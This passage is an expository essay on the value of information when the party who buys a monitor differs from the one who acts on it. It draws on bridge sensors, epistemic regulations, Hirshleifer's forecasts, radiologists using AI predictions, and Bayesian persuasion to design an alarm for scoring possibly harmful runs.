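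At lower priors, the same manager can raise the VoI, contrary to the paper's conclusion that a separate manager never does. That conclusion is sure to hold only when both parties have the same default. At a prior of 0.30, the owner would close the bridge without a sensor, but the manager would leave it open. With the paper's inputs, the sensor is worth about $173,000 to the owner if the manager uses it and about $55,000 if she uses it herself. Its value to her with the manager using it stays high until the prior reaches 0.37, where his default changes and the value drops from about $220,000 to about $33,000.

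Because the condition compares thresholds, it can give a wrong answer if an analyst doesn't check the defaults separately. The 2019 conference paper by Verzobio, Bolognani and colleagues contains this kind of error. Its formula gives a negative value for every prior above 0.48, but the manager in the paper closes the bridge by default only when the prior is above 0.53.

### A cautious user can also make a monitor harmful

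Verzobio and colleagues also conclude that the value can be negative only if the manager is more risk-seeking than the owner. This is true when both would take the cautious action without monitoring, as they assume. If both would instead let the activity continue, the value can be negative when the manager is more cautious than the owner.

Suppose the company loses 40 from either mistake, and one run in five is still harmful. Its R is now 4, so without the score it lets every run continue, at an expected loss of 0.2 × 40 = 8. If it used the score itself, it would stop runs scoring above 0.8 and its expected loss would be 6.4, so the score would again be worth 1.6.

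The user now counts a missed harmful run as 120 and a needless stop as 40. The stop ratio is 4/3, so this user also lets every run continue by default. With the score, the user stops every run that scores above 0.57. The company loses 2.61 from missed harm and 5.88 from needless stops, a total of 8.49, and the score is worth −0.49. The figure is the same as for the operations team because the two problems are identical once the two states and the two actions are exchanged.

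Here the user cares three times as much about missed harm as the company does, and the monitor makes the company worse off by prompting stops that would not otherwise happen. The monitor's value to the company is negative for any user who lets runs continue by default and stops them at a threshold below 0.6.

Both examples follow from a general rule. When two parties have the same beliefs and each uses a single threshold, the monitor can have negative value only if the user has the same default as the purchaser but holds it less firmly. The operations team, for instance, prefers stopping to continuing, as the company does, but by a smaller margin, so weaker evidence is enough to change its mind.

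If the purchaser and user have different defaults, the monitor's value to the purchaser cannot be negative. A user who continues by default when the purchaser would stop must be less cautious than she is. Any signal alarming enough to make that user stop would also make the purchaser stop, so she approves of every change the monitor causes. The same argument works in reverse for a user who stops by default when the purchaser would continue.

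The rule also shows why "risk-seeking" is a misleading label for the harmful user. The operations team acts differently from the company because it bears more of the cost of a needless stop, not because it likes to gamble. Verzobio and colleagues name different appetites for risk as the main cause of a negative value, but they gave the two parties the same beliefs and the same estimates of cost in dollars, so no other difference could have produced it.

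### Rules that force an action

Verzobio and colleagues suggest that a standard or a fixed procedure could make the manager act as the owner would wish. But a rule that serves someone else's priorities can also make information harmful. Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, study an asset owner who can choose whether to inspect but must obey a safety regulation afterwards. An *epistemic constraint* is a rule that depends on what people believe about the asset, such as an order to repair it whenever the probability of failure exceeds a limit.

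In the main example, a failure costs the owner three times as much as a repair, so she would repair the asset only if the probability of failure were above one third. A failure costs society ten times as much as a repair, so the regulation requires a repair when the probability is above 10 per cent. Suppose the probability is just under 10 per cent and someone offers a free inspection. The inspection gives a reading that is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 if the asset is sound or 2 if it will fail.

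Any reading above 1.5 would push the probability over the limit and force a repair. This would happen with 69 per cent of the assets that will fail and 31 per cent of the sound ones. If a repair costs 1, each justified repair saves the owner 2 and each needless one costs her 1. On average, the inspection therefore saves her 0.1 × 0.69 × 2, or about 0.14, and costs her 0.9 × 0.31 × 1, or about 0.28, so she would pay up to 14 per cent of the repair cost to avoid the inspection, the figure Pozzi and colleagues report.

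If the probability is just over 10 per cent, the same inspection is worth 56 per cent of the repair cost to her, because she would otherwise have to repair and a good reading would release her from that. Pozzi and colleagues call this overvaluation. Near the limit, even a very weak signal can have a value of up to 35 per cent of the repair cost in this example, either positive or negative, because a slight change in the probability decides whether she has to pay for the repair.

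In the conditional VoI, the regulation is the user. The owner buys and reads the inspection, but the rule determines the action according to society's costs. Below the limit, the default is to leave the asset alone both for the owner and under the rule, though less evidence is needed to change the action under the rule. Just above the limit, the defaults differ. Pozzi and colleagues prove a matching result for rules in general, that a rule can raise the value of information to the owner only if, before she has the information, it already forces her to take an action she would not choose herself.

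The problem arises when the reading itself triggers the obligation. A rule that depends on the asset's actual state does not cause it. For example, an analyst can represent a ban on using a damaged bridge by assigning an infinite loss to using the bridge when it is damaged, and the ordinary theorem still applies. *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (Li and Pozzi, 2021) makes the role of the reading explicit by assuming that the owner must share everything she learns with the regulator. An owner who could keep the reading private could act as if she had never seen it. The paper also extends the analysis to assets that people inspect and repair repeatedly, where the value of one reading also depends on whether more will follow.

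Pozzi and colleagues argue that people under such rules are acting rationally, which is more convincing than Verzobio and colleagues' description of their decisions as irrational. The owner in Pozzi and colleagues' model chooses the best course that the regulation allows, which includes refusing the inspection. They see a similar incentive in the legal distinction between negligence and recklessness. The law usually punishes people more severely for knowingly exposing others to a risk than for failing to notice it, so some people may prefer not to find out. As a practical example, Pozzi and colleagues cite Steve Rayner's account of an environmental clean-up whose managers took few field samples, to reduce the chance of contradicting a computer model that predicted success.

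The inspection in the example is harmful only from the owner's point of view. The regulation requires repairs at the right probability given society's costs, so society would always want a free inspection.

### Rivals and markets that react

Information can also hurt someone because other people learn it and respond. Pozzi and colleagues give the example of an entrepreneur who shares a market with a competitor. A piece of news may be useless to her but help him improve his strategy and take some of her customers, so she would prefer that nobody had it. Verzobio and colleagues put Baiman's *Evaluation And Choice Of Internal Information-Systems Within A Multiperson World* (1975) in the same category of work on competing decision makers.

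In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) shows how much the value of information depends on who else has it. In his example, many identical people each own 100 units of corn now. Next year each will have 200 units if conditions are good (probability 0.6) and 80 if they are bad. They can trade claims to next year's corn before they know what conditions will be.

If one person learns privately that conditions will be good, he can sell his claim to corn in the bad state, which he knows is worthless, and buy another 133 units in the good state. The prospect of learning the state in advance raises his expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. But if everyone learns it at the same time, prices adjust before anyone can gain by trading. Each person consumes what they would have consumed anyway, and expected utility stays at 9.54. The community should therefore pay nothing for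 a public forecast, and any resources it spends producing one are wasted.

In this example the forecast has a social value of zero, and only its cost makes the total negative. Public information can also do direct harm if it arrives before people have agreed to share their risks. Suppose one farmer will harvest 200 units in a wet year and 80 in a dry one, another will harvest the reverse, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. If they agree to pool their harvests, each is certain of 140 units. If a reliable forecast comes out first, the farmer who expects the good harvest has no reason to pool, so before the forecast each faces an even chance of 200 or 80. With the logarithmic utility that Hirshleifer uses, that gamble is worth only as much as a certain 126 units, so both farmers would pay to delay the forecast.

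Hirshleifer finds that public information regains its value when people can use it to change what they produce. He adds an investment that can yield extra corn in either the good state or the bad one, but not both. A public forecast leads everyone to invest for the state that will occur. A person who has the forecast privately may still invest for the wrong state, because he can sell the resulting claims to people who do not know the claims are worthless.

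## When purchaser and user hold different beliefs

So far the purchaser and the user have disagreed only about how bad each mistake is. But two people who weigh every outcome alike can still act differently because they hold different beliefs. Bolognani and colleagues list three other reasons for disagreement, all of them differences in belief: different priors, different readings of the signal, and different expectations about what an action will lead to.

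### Two sets of beliefs in one formula

The conditional VoI needs only a small change to allow for this. Let E_U be an expectation that uses the user's probabilities and E_P one that uses the purchaser's:

a(y) = the action that maximizes E_U(user's utility | signal y)

a₀ = the action that maximizes E_U(user's utility)

Conditional VoI = E_P[ purchaser's utility from a(y) ] − E_P[ purchaser's utility from a₀ ]

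The user's beliefs and utility determine the action. The purchaser's beliefs determine how often she expects each signal and how well she expects each action to turn out. The price depends on her beliefs because she must decide whether to pay based on what she expects to gain. If she used the user's probabilities instead, she could pay for a monitor that she expects to make her worse off.

#### Different priors

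Suppose the company in the running example hires an optimistic contractor that has the same costs as the company but believes that only one run in 13 is harmful, not one in five. The contractor's stop ratio is R\* = 12 × 10/160 = 0.75, so it stops every run by default and, with the score, only those scoring above 3/7, or about 0.43. The operations team, which loses 30 from a needless stop, has the same threshold. The score is therefore worth −0.49 per run to the company whether the contractor or the operations team uses it.

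The contractor would disagree. Under its own probabilities, the score cuts the expected loss from 9.23 to 5.27 and is worth 3.96 per run, so the contractor would sincerely advise the company to buy it.

Two parties can have different utilities without either being mistaken, but if their priors differ, at least one is wrong about how often runs are harmful, and it may be the purchaser. If the company had treated its 20 per cent as certain and now gave the contractor's figure a weight of 11 per cent, its estimate would fall to 18.6 per cent, and the score would no longer have a negative value. A purchaser to whom a monitor looks slightly harmful in an optimist's hands should therefore check her own prior before refusing to buy.

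#### Different readings of the signal

A sceptical contractor might share the company's costs and prior but believe that, half the time, the software produces a random number between 0 and 1. To this contractor, even a score of zero lowers the probability of harm only to 7.7 per cent, above the break-even point of 5.9 per cent. The contractor therefore stops every run, so the monitor is worth nothing to the company.

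Milder doubts reduce the score's value only slightly. A contractor that suspects that a fifth of the scores are random numbers stops runs that score above 0.125, and the score's value falls from 1.6 to 1.38. The value reaches zero when the suspected share is 40 per cent.

A user can also trust the score too much. A contractor that counts each score twice, as if two independent monitors had agreed, stops runs that score above one third, and the monitor's value falls to 0.89. If it counts each score four times, the value is −0.24. In the extreme case, the contractor ignores its prior and stops only the runs that score above 0.5, which leaves the company 2 per run worse off than with no monitor. With these numbers, excessive trust can do more damage than distrust, which at worst reduces the monitor's value to zero.

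When the user misreads the scores, a monitor can also hurt a purchaser whose default differs from the user's. This cannot happen when their beliefs differ only in their priors, because both parties still treat a higher score as stronger evidence of harm. But suppose a team loses 80 from a needless stop, lets every run continue by default, and wrongly believes that low scores signal danger. It would stop the runs that score below one third, which are the safest ones, and the company would lose 0.89 per run.

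#### Different expectations about the action

A third contractor might agree with the company about the costs, the prior and the score, but believe that a later check will catch two out of three harmful runs before they do any damage. It then expects to lose 53.3, rather than 160, from releasing a harmful run. Its stop ratio is 4 × 10/53.3 = 0.75, and its threshold is again 3/7. If the company is right that no such check exists, the score is again worth −0.49 to the company.

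### What a user's choices can reveal

Three users now behave identically for different reasons.

| | Operations team | Optimistic contractor | Contractor relying on a later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from a needless stop | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Prior probability of harm | 1/5 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| Expected loss from releasing a harmful run | 160 | 160 | 53.3 |
| Stop ratio R\* | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Threshold | 3/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 |
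| Value of the score to the company | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.49 |
| Probability of harm at the threshold, by the user's beliefs | 15.8% | 5.9% | 15.8% |

Someone who watched these users decide on thousands of runs could work out R\* but could not tell whether it came from their beliefs or their utilities. Even R\* is certain only if the users read the score correctly, because misreading it also moves the threshold.

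*Belief identification by proxy* (2023) makes the general point that, under uncertainty, several combinations of beliefs and utilities can predict the same choices. An analyst who wants to know someone's actual beliefs therefore has to assume something about utility that those choices cannot confirm. The problem gets worse if people also make mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers preferences from sequences of actions while allowing for false beliefs and inconsistent planning, and finds that a few actions are often not enough to identify one set of preferences.

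This doesn't affect the purchase, because the price is the same for all three users, but it matters when conditions change. Suppose the company tells all three that it has assembled a batch in which exactly half of the runs are harmful, and they believe it. The optimistic contractor then stops runs above 0.06, which is the company's own threshold for such a batch, while the other two stop runs above 0.16.

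The company could also ask each user how likely harm is in a run they are only just willing to release. The optimistic contractor would answer 5.9 per cent, and the other two would answer 15.8 per cent. To tell those two apart, the company would then have to ask what happens after a harmful run gets through.

Shared evidence can resolve a disagreement about the rate of harm, but not one that comes from different losses. Suppose the optimistic contractor has a weak prior, equivalent to having seen only 13 past runs, one of them harmful. The company and the contractor then audit 100 runs together and find that 20 are harmful. The contractor's estimate rises to 21 in 113, its threshold falls to about 0.21, and the score becomes worth 1.59 to the company, almost the full 1.6. The same audit would leave the operations team's threshold at 3/7, because the team already agreed about the rate of harm.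 Changing that threshold would require changing the team's losses from stopped runs.

Shared evidence brings beliefs together only if both parties take it in. *Belief patterns with information processing* (Vaccari, 2024) shows how two people who follow Bayes' rule can come to disagree more after receiving the same evidence. In the paper's example, each wins 1 for guessing correctly whether state A or state B is true. Helen (the names are added here) starts with a probability of 0.7 for A, and Leo with 0.3. One part of the evidence takes no effort to read and is right 60 per cent of the time, while the other takes effort and is right 80 per cent of the time.

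The free part favours A, so Helen's probability rises to 0.78 and Leo's to 0.39. Reading the rest is then worth only about 0.02 to Helen, who is already fairly sure, but 0.19 to Leo. If reading is worth the effort only when its value exceeds 0.1, only Leo reads on. He finds that the rest favours B, and his probability for A drops to 0.14. The gap between them has grown from 0.4 to 0.64, although neither has reasoned incorrectly. The gap between a purchaser and a confident user may grow in the same way if the purchaser sends an audit report and the user reads only the summary.

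### How people read machine predictions

The best evidence on misreading comes from an experiment with professional radiologists. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with the same structure as the formula above. The radiologist chooses an action based on their own belief, and the true probabilities determine how good that action is. The researchers could use the true probabilities in place of the purchaser's beliefs because they had a standard to check the diagnoses against.

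The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist read X-rays in four ways: alone, with an AI prediction, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. Some read the same patients' X-rays in all four ways, at least two weeks apart, so that the researchers could compare one person's judgment of one case with and without the AI. The radiologists reported a probability for each medical condition they were looking for and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

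The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, the average gap between their reported probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3 per cent, but their average accuracy did not improve. Access to clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

The AI's average effect on accuracy combines gains and losses that cancel out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. People who followed Bayes' rule with correct beliefs would not have done worse on average with the AI's predictions in either group of cases.

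To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fit a model in which the radiologist's final log odds (the logarithm of the odds) are a weighted sum of the evidence from the AI and the radiologist's own log odds:

log odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (own log odds)

A reader who combines the two correctly has b = d = 1. The best-fitting model has b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the correct weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*. If a user in the running example discounted the score as heavily but kept the right prior, they would release only runs that scored below about 0.005, and the score would be worth 0.08 to the company instead of 1.6.

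The AI made some readings worse because of *signal dependence neglect*, which means treating the AI's prediction as independent of one's own judgment when both come from the same X-ray. Automation neglect alone cannot explain the harm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a person who gives full weight to their own information and too little to the AI's still changes their mind only when someone who combined the two correctly would.

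For example, suppose that 10 per cent of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts one patient's probability at 60 per cent, and the AI gives 30 per cent. Taken alone, the AI's figure is evidence for the condition because it is above the base rate, so a radiologist who treats it as independent becomes more confident. But if the AI usually gives a much higher figure for X-rays that look this suspicious, 30 per cent is a reason to become less confident. In the experiment, the radiologists' way of combining evidence implied an adjustment in the wrong direction in 22.5 per cent of assessments. In those cases, seeing the AI's prediction increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas combining the evidence correctly would have reduced it by 0.085.

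Before starting, the radiologists received the kind of shared evidence that should correct a misreading. They learned how the AI had performed in earlier research, saw 50 example cases with its output, and had to pass a comprehension test. This suggests that information about a monitor's accuracy may not be enough to correct a misreading, although the experiment did not compare different kinds of training. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. The AI model dates from 2019, so the results are more informative about how people combine evidence than about how well current systems read X-rays.

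Because the radiologists reported probabilities as well as recommendations, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate their beliefs separately from how bad they considered each kind of error. With the recommendations alone, they could not have told a radiologist who feared missing a condition from one who thought the condition was common. The median radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed condition.

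A user could put little weight on the AI for more than one reason. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) separates a belief about how much the AI's evidence overlaps with the user's own from a general discount on anything the AI contributes. To tell these apart, an analyst has to observe people working with several AIs that overlap with human judgment to different degrees. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that overlap reduces how much new information the AI adds, even when the user makes no mistake, and that a user who ignores the overlap also counts the shared information twice.

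*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an experiment with a simpler task and 377 participants in the United States. In each of 160 rounds, a participant looked at a photograph of a face and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. An AI then said "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and the participant could revise the estimate. About half of the participants knew how accurate the AI was and how often it gave each answer to people of each age group. The others knew nothing about its accuracy.

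On average, the participants moved seven percentage points towards the AI's answer. They barely moved when it confirmed something they were already sure of, and moved most when it contradicted a confident judgment. Both groups showed this pattern, so knowing the AI's accuracy did not remove it.

The pattern is a problem for the weighted formula in the radiology study, because evidence added to log odds changes a probability most when that probability is near one half and least when it is near 0 or 1. Kovach and colleagues found that two other rules, which do not use Bayes' rule, predicted the average revisions better. A purchaser who used the weighted formula to predict a user's behaviour could therefore underestimate how strongly a confident user reacts to a contrary signal. However, the participants were judging faces online, and experienced professionals may react differently.

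People may also treat alarms and reassurances differently. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) compared people's judgments of whether someone was lying with an AI's. Participants departed from a high-accuracy AI's rating by 26 points on average when it was very confident that someone was deceptive, and by 15 when it was equally confident that someone was truthful. A user who behaved this way would discount a monitor's high scores more than its low ones, so a single measure of trust in the monitor would not capture the difference.

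### Measuring the information that a team leaves unused

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure how much a signal could still add to the decisions that people or AI systems already make. They assume that any information a person uses will leave a trace in that person's decisions. They then imagine an ideal decision maker who knows how the decisions and signals relate to the truth, and compare how well this ideal decision maker could do in two situations:

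Unused value of signal V = R(D and V) − R(D)

R(D) is the highest expected payoff for someone who sees only the existing decisions D, and R(D and V) is the highest for someone who also sees the signal V. Guo and colleagues call the difference agent-complementary information value. If it is small, either the signal carries little information about the truth or the decisions already reflect that information.

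They apply the same approach to a study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or fake. The AI's predictions contained about 65 per cent of the total value of the available information. People's judgments contained about 15 per cent when they worked alone, and only about 30 per cent after they had seen the AI's predictions. An ideal decision maker would have done better with the AI's predictions alone than with the judgments of people who had seen them.

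This quantity differs from the conditional VoI in who acts and in the starting point. Guo and colleagues use one payoff function, one set of probabilities and an ideal user instead of the actual one, so their figure is never negative. They also start from the decisions people already make, not from the user's default. The table applies both measures to the running example, with the company's costs and beliefs as the standard. Its first column of figures shows how much the score could still improve the decisions each user makes with it.

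| User of the score | Value left unused | Conditional VoI to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | 0.32 | 1.28 |
| Sceptical contractor | 1.6 | 0 |
| Optimistic contractor | 1.6 | −0.49 |
| Sales team | 1.6 | 20.54 |

For the safety team, the unused value equals the disagreement loss, and the two columns add up to the unconditional VoI of 1.6. The other three users all leave 1.6 unused, although the value of the score differs greatly depending on which of them uses it. The optimistic contractor's decisions depend on the score, but an ideal decision maker who knew only that this contractor had released a run would put the probability of harm at 6.4 per cent and stop the run anyway. The contractor's decisions are therefore no more useful to the ideal decision maker than those of the sceptical contractor, who ignores the score. The measure does not count either the harm that the optimistic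 contractor does with the score or the much larger harm that the sales team would do without it.

An earlier paper on the same approach, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), acknowledges that its method measures what an ideal decision maker could gain. The measure is useful for estimating what better training or a clearer explanation might achieve, but a purchaser who used it as a price limit could pay 1.6 for a score that would make her worse off.

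Guo and colleagues also tested how much of the potential gain people achieve. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, but one used two features that the researchers had disguised so that people could not interpret them. By the researchers' measure, that model had about 1.8 times as much to add to human judgment. Yet it reduced people's average percentage error only slightly more, by 6.24 points compared with 5.96 for the other model.

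A new kind of explanation that highlighted the features where the AI had most to add raised the better model's improvement from 5.96 points with no explanation to 6.94. The experiment shows that people can recover some unused value when someone points it out. It doesn't show how much they would recover in ordinary work, because the researchers created the missing information themselves.

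## Choosing what the monitor shows its user

In the examples so far, the user has nearly always seen everything the monitor produced. But a purchaser can often decide what the monitor displays. She could show the user the exact score, a warning light or nothing, and the user may act differently in each case. Kamenica (2019) distinguishes three ways to influence what people do: change their incentives, make an action easier for them, or give them information. Economists call the study of the third *information design*, and Bergemann and Morris survey it.

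### The purchaser's payoff at each belief

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies the simplest version of the problem, with one sender and one receiver. The sender chooses a signal, which sets how likely each message is in each state. The receiver knows how the signal works, sees the message, updates by Bayes' rule and picks an action. The sender cannot pay the receiver or alter the message after the signal produces it.

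In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both think 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. With no evidence the judge always acquits, and with a perfect investigation she convicts 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. When it does, the probability of guilt is one half, just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows 70 per cent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

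A purchaser who chooses a monitor for someone else is in the same position as the prosecutor. To find the best design, we can plot her expected payoff against the user's belief. The table lists the company's expected payoff for different beliefs of its operations team. A needless stop costs the team $30,000 but the company only $10,000. Payoffs are expected losses with a minus sign, in thousands of dollars.

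| Probability that the run is harmful | Company's payoff if it decides | Company's payoff if the operations team decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.9% | −9.4 | −9.4 |
| Just below 15.8% | −8.4 | −25.3 |
| Just above 15.8% | −8.4 | −8.4 |
| 20% (the prior) | −8 | −8 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

When the company decides, its payoff falls in a straight line until 5.9 per cent, where the company switches from releasing runs to stopping them, and then rises in a straight line. The operations team doesn't switch until 15.8 per cent, so when the team decides, the company's payoff keeps falling until that point and then jumps up.

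A monitor replaces the prior with a set of posteriors whose average is the prior. The VoI is the average of the payoffs at those posteriors, minus the payoff at the prior. The first curve is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never falls below it, so the average payoff is never lower than the payoff at the prior. The second curve is not convex because of the jump, so the average can be lower. For example, a signal that moved the team's belief to 15 or 25 per cent with equal probability would give the company payoffs of −24 and −7.5. Their average is −15.75, which is worse than the −8 the company gets with no signal.

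Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is best for the sender if the payoff curve is convex, and no disclosure is best if it is concave (curved the other way). For other shapes, the sender's payoff from the best signal is the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that never passes below the payoff curve. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) extend the method to signals that cost more the more uncertainty they are expected to remove.

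Applying the method directly to the company gives a monitor that always reveals the truth, because both teams and the company agree about what to do when they are certain. But the company has only the score. Kamenica and Gentzkow deal with this by treating the most informative signal available as if it were the state. The company then chooses how much of the score to show.

### Replacing the score with an alarm

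Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender loses nothing by limiting herself to recommendations the receiver is willing to follow. If several messages lead to the same action, she can merge them into one. The operations team has only two actions, so an on-off alarm is enough.

Suppose the company hides the score and gives the team an alarm that goes off whenever the score is above 0.2, the company's own threshold. The alarm goes off for 96 per cent of harmful runs and 64 per cent of sound ones. The probability of harm is 27.3 per cent when it goes off and 2.7 per cent when it doesn't. The team's break-even point of 15.8 per cent lies between them, so the team stops every run that sets off the alarm and releases the rest. The company's expected loss is 6.4, the same as if it had made every decision itself, and the monitor is worth the full 1.6 per run, compared with −0.49 when the same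 team sees the full score.

The alarm works because it puts runs with very different scores into one group. A team that sees the full score releases runs that score between 0.2 and 0.43 because it knows they are only moderately dangerous. If the team sees only the alarm, it cannot tell a run that scored 0.25 from one that scored 0.9, so it stops them all because the runs in the group are, on average, dangerous enough to stop.

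To find out which users would follow an alarm, let it sound above a score of c. A user stops a run when the likelihood ratio of what they see exceeds their stop ratio R\*. The likelihood ratio of the alarm is (1 − c²)/(1 − c)², which simplifies to (1 + c)/(1 − c). The likelihood ratio of silence is c²/(1 − (1 − c)²), or c/(2 − c). The user therefore follows the alarm under two conditions:

Stop when it sounds: R\* ≤ (1 + c)/(1 − c)

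Release when it is silent: R\* ≥ c/(2 − c)

With c = 0.2, these limits are 1.5 and 1/9, and any user whose R\* lies between them makes the decisions the company would make. The safety team (0.125), the operations team (0.75) and the sales team (1.25) are all within this range. The sales team releases every run by default, so the alarm reduces the company's expected loss from 32 to 6.4. The alarm is therefore worth 25.6 to the company when the sales team uses it, compared with 20.5 for the full score.

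As with the full score, the value is highest for the team whose default causes the largest loss. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the sender is always better off when the receiver's preferences are closer to hers, but she can gain less from persuasion if this changes the receiver's default.

### Users who would ignore the alarm

A launch team that loses 80 from a needless stop and 160 from a missed harmful run has an R\* of 2, so it stops a run only if the probability of harm is above one third. An alarm set at 0.2 raises that probability only to 27.3 per cent. The team would release every run whether or not the alarm sounded, so the alarm is worth nothing to the company.

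The company can make the alarm more convincing by sounding it less often. Solving (1 + c)/(1 − c) = 2 gives a threshold of c = 1/3. At this threshold, the company misses one ninth of the harmful runs and stops four ninths of the sound ones, at an expected loss of 7.1. The monitor is then worth 24.9. It would be worth 0.7 more if the team followed the original alarm, and 8 less if this team saw the full score. No other display of the score does better, because the company has to leave some runs out of the flagged group to make that group look dangerous enough, and it loses least by leaving out those with the lowest scores.

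When this alarm sounds, the launch team is indifferent between stopping and releasing, like the judge at 50 per cent. The calculation assumes that the team then does what the company wants, as Kamenica and Gentzkow assume throughout. A careful company would set the alarm a little above 1/3. The team gains nothing from the alarm, since its expected loss is 32 with or without it.

Very cautious users ignore silence instead. If a user counts a missed harmful run as 800 and a needless stop as 10, R\* is 0.05, and the user will release silent runs only if the alarm sounds for every run above about 0.095. With that alarm, the monitor is worth 1.16 to the company, compared with 0.67 when it shows the full score.

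These calculations require the company to know R\* at least roughly. The safety team follows an alarm only if it is set at 0.22 or below, and the launch team only if it is set at 0.33 or above, so no single alarm works for both. Kosterina studies a sender who does not know the receiver's prior and plans for the worst prior the sender considers possible. Kosterina's example is a drug company that must design an experiment for a regulator, knowing only a lower limit on the regulator's confidence that the drug is safe.

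### When the purchaser and user have different priors

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that both parties start with the same prior. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, let the priors differ but still assume that the parties agree on the probability of each message in each state. One party's posterior then determines the other's, whatever the signal.

With two states, the rule is that the ratio between the two parties' odds of harm never changes. The optimistic contractor from the previous section believes that one run in 13 is harmful, so the contractor's odds of harm are always a third of the company's. When the alarm at 0.2 sounds, the company puts the probability of harm at 27.3 per cent and the contractor puts it at 11.1 per cent. The contractor's estimate is still above its break-even point of 5.9 per cent, so the contractor stops the run. The obedience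 conditions need no adjustment because R\* already includes the user's prior.

Alonso and Câmara also show how to turn the problem into one with a shared prior. The company adopts the contractor's prior and multiplies its own loss in each state by the ratio of its original prior to the contractor's. Its loss from a missed harmful run becomes 160 × (1/5)/(1/13) = 416, and its loss from a needless stop becomes 10 × (4/5)/(12/13), or about 8.7. Its choices stay the same, but these figures are no longer its actual losses, which is one reason Alonso and Câmara usually keep the two priors separate.

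Different priors can also give the sender a new reason to provide information. In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put as much effort as possible into a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. The politician gives the three values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, so she expects a benefit of 1.1. The bureaucrat gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so he expects 1.7. If they agreed on the prior, no test could raise his average effort. Because they disagree, she expects a test that fully reveals the benefit to lower his average effort from 1.7 to 1.1.

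But she can gain from a test that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, he rules out 1.5 and his effort rises to 1.83. She thinks the second result is 90 per cent likely, so she expects his effort to average 1.8. He thinks it is 60 per cent likely, so he expects an average of 1.7, the same as without the test. Her expected gain therefore depends on her own prior being right.

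Alonso and Câmara prove that a sender can find such a test for almost any pair of priors if there are at least three states, the receiver's action depends only on his expectation of the state, and the sender's payoff always changes with that action. The result does not cover the company's problem, which has only two states.

The requirement that both parties understand the signal the same way matters more here. The sceptical contractor, who thinks half the scores are random, would stop a run even after a score of zero. A silent alarm combines that score with worse ones, so this contractor would release nothing at any alarm setting. The alarm works for a contractor who trusts the score too much. One who counts every signal twice would follow an alarm at 0.2, and the monitor's value would rise from 0.89 with the full score to 1.6.

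### What could undo the alarm

The most common objection to Bayesian persuasion is that the sender has to commit to the design. Suppose the company could change the alarm's threshold without the launch team noticing. Once the team trusted an alarm set at 1/3, the company would want to lower the threshold to 0.2 to stop the runs in between as well. A team that expected this would ignore the alarm, and the gain of 24.9 would disappear. The company has no reason to change the threshold for the other three teams, because their alarms are already set where it wants them. Commitment is a problem only when the company has to move the alarm away from its own threshold to make the user follow it.

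Even then, a simple check may be enough to keep the company to its promise. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, summarise a 2024 paper by Lin and Liu on a sender who can secretly change the signal as long as each message appears as often as promised. An alarm set at 1/3 sounds on 53 per cent of runs and one set at 0.2 sounds on 70 per cent, so the launch team could detect the change by counting alarms. If the company has to keep to 53 per cent, it can do no better than sound the alarm for the highest scores, as it promised. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples of commitment, such as schools that adopt a coarse grading policy and medical researchers who must register a trial before they enrol anyone.

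A second difficulty is that the user may see the raw logs. The operations team has a reason to look for them, because by its own reckoning it loses 16.6 per run with the alarm and would lose 13.7 with the full score. It would lose 24 with neither. If it can reconstruct the score, the alarm adds nothing and the value to the company returns to −0.49. If it has only weaker evidence, independent of the score, it will override the alarm only when that evidence at least halves the odds of harm. The sales team will override the alarm if its own evidence cuts the odds by more than a sixth. Setting the alarm at 0.3 would raise the sales team's threshold to about a third and reduce the value to the company by 0.4 per run.

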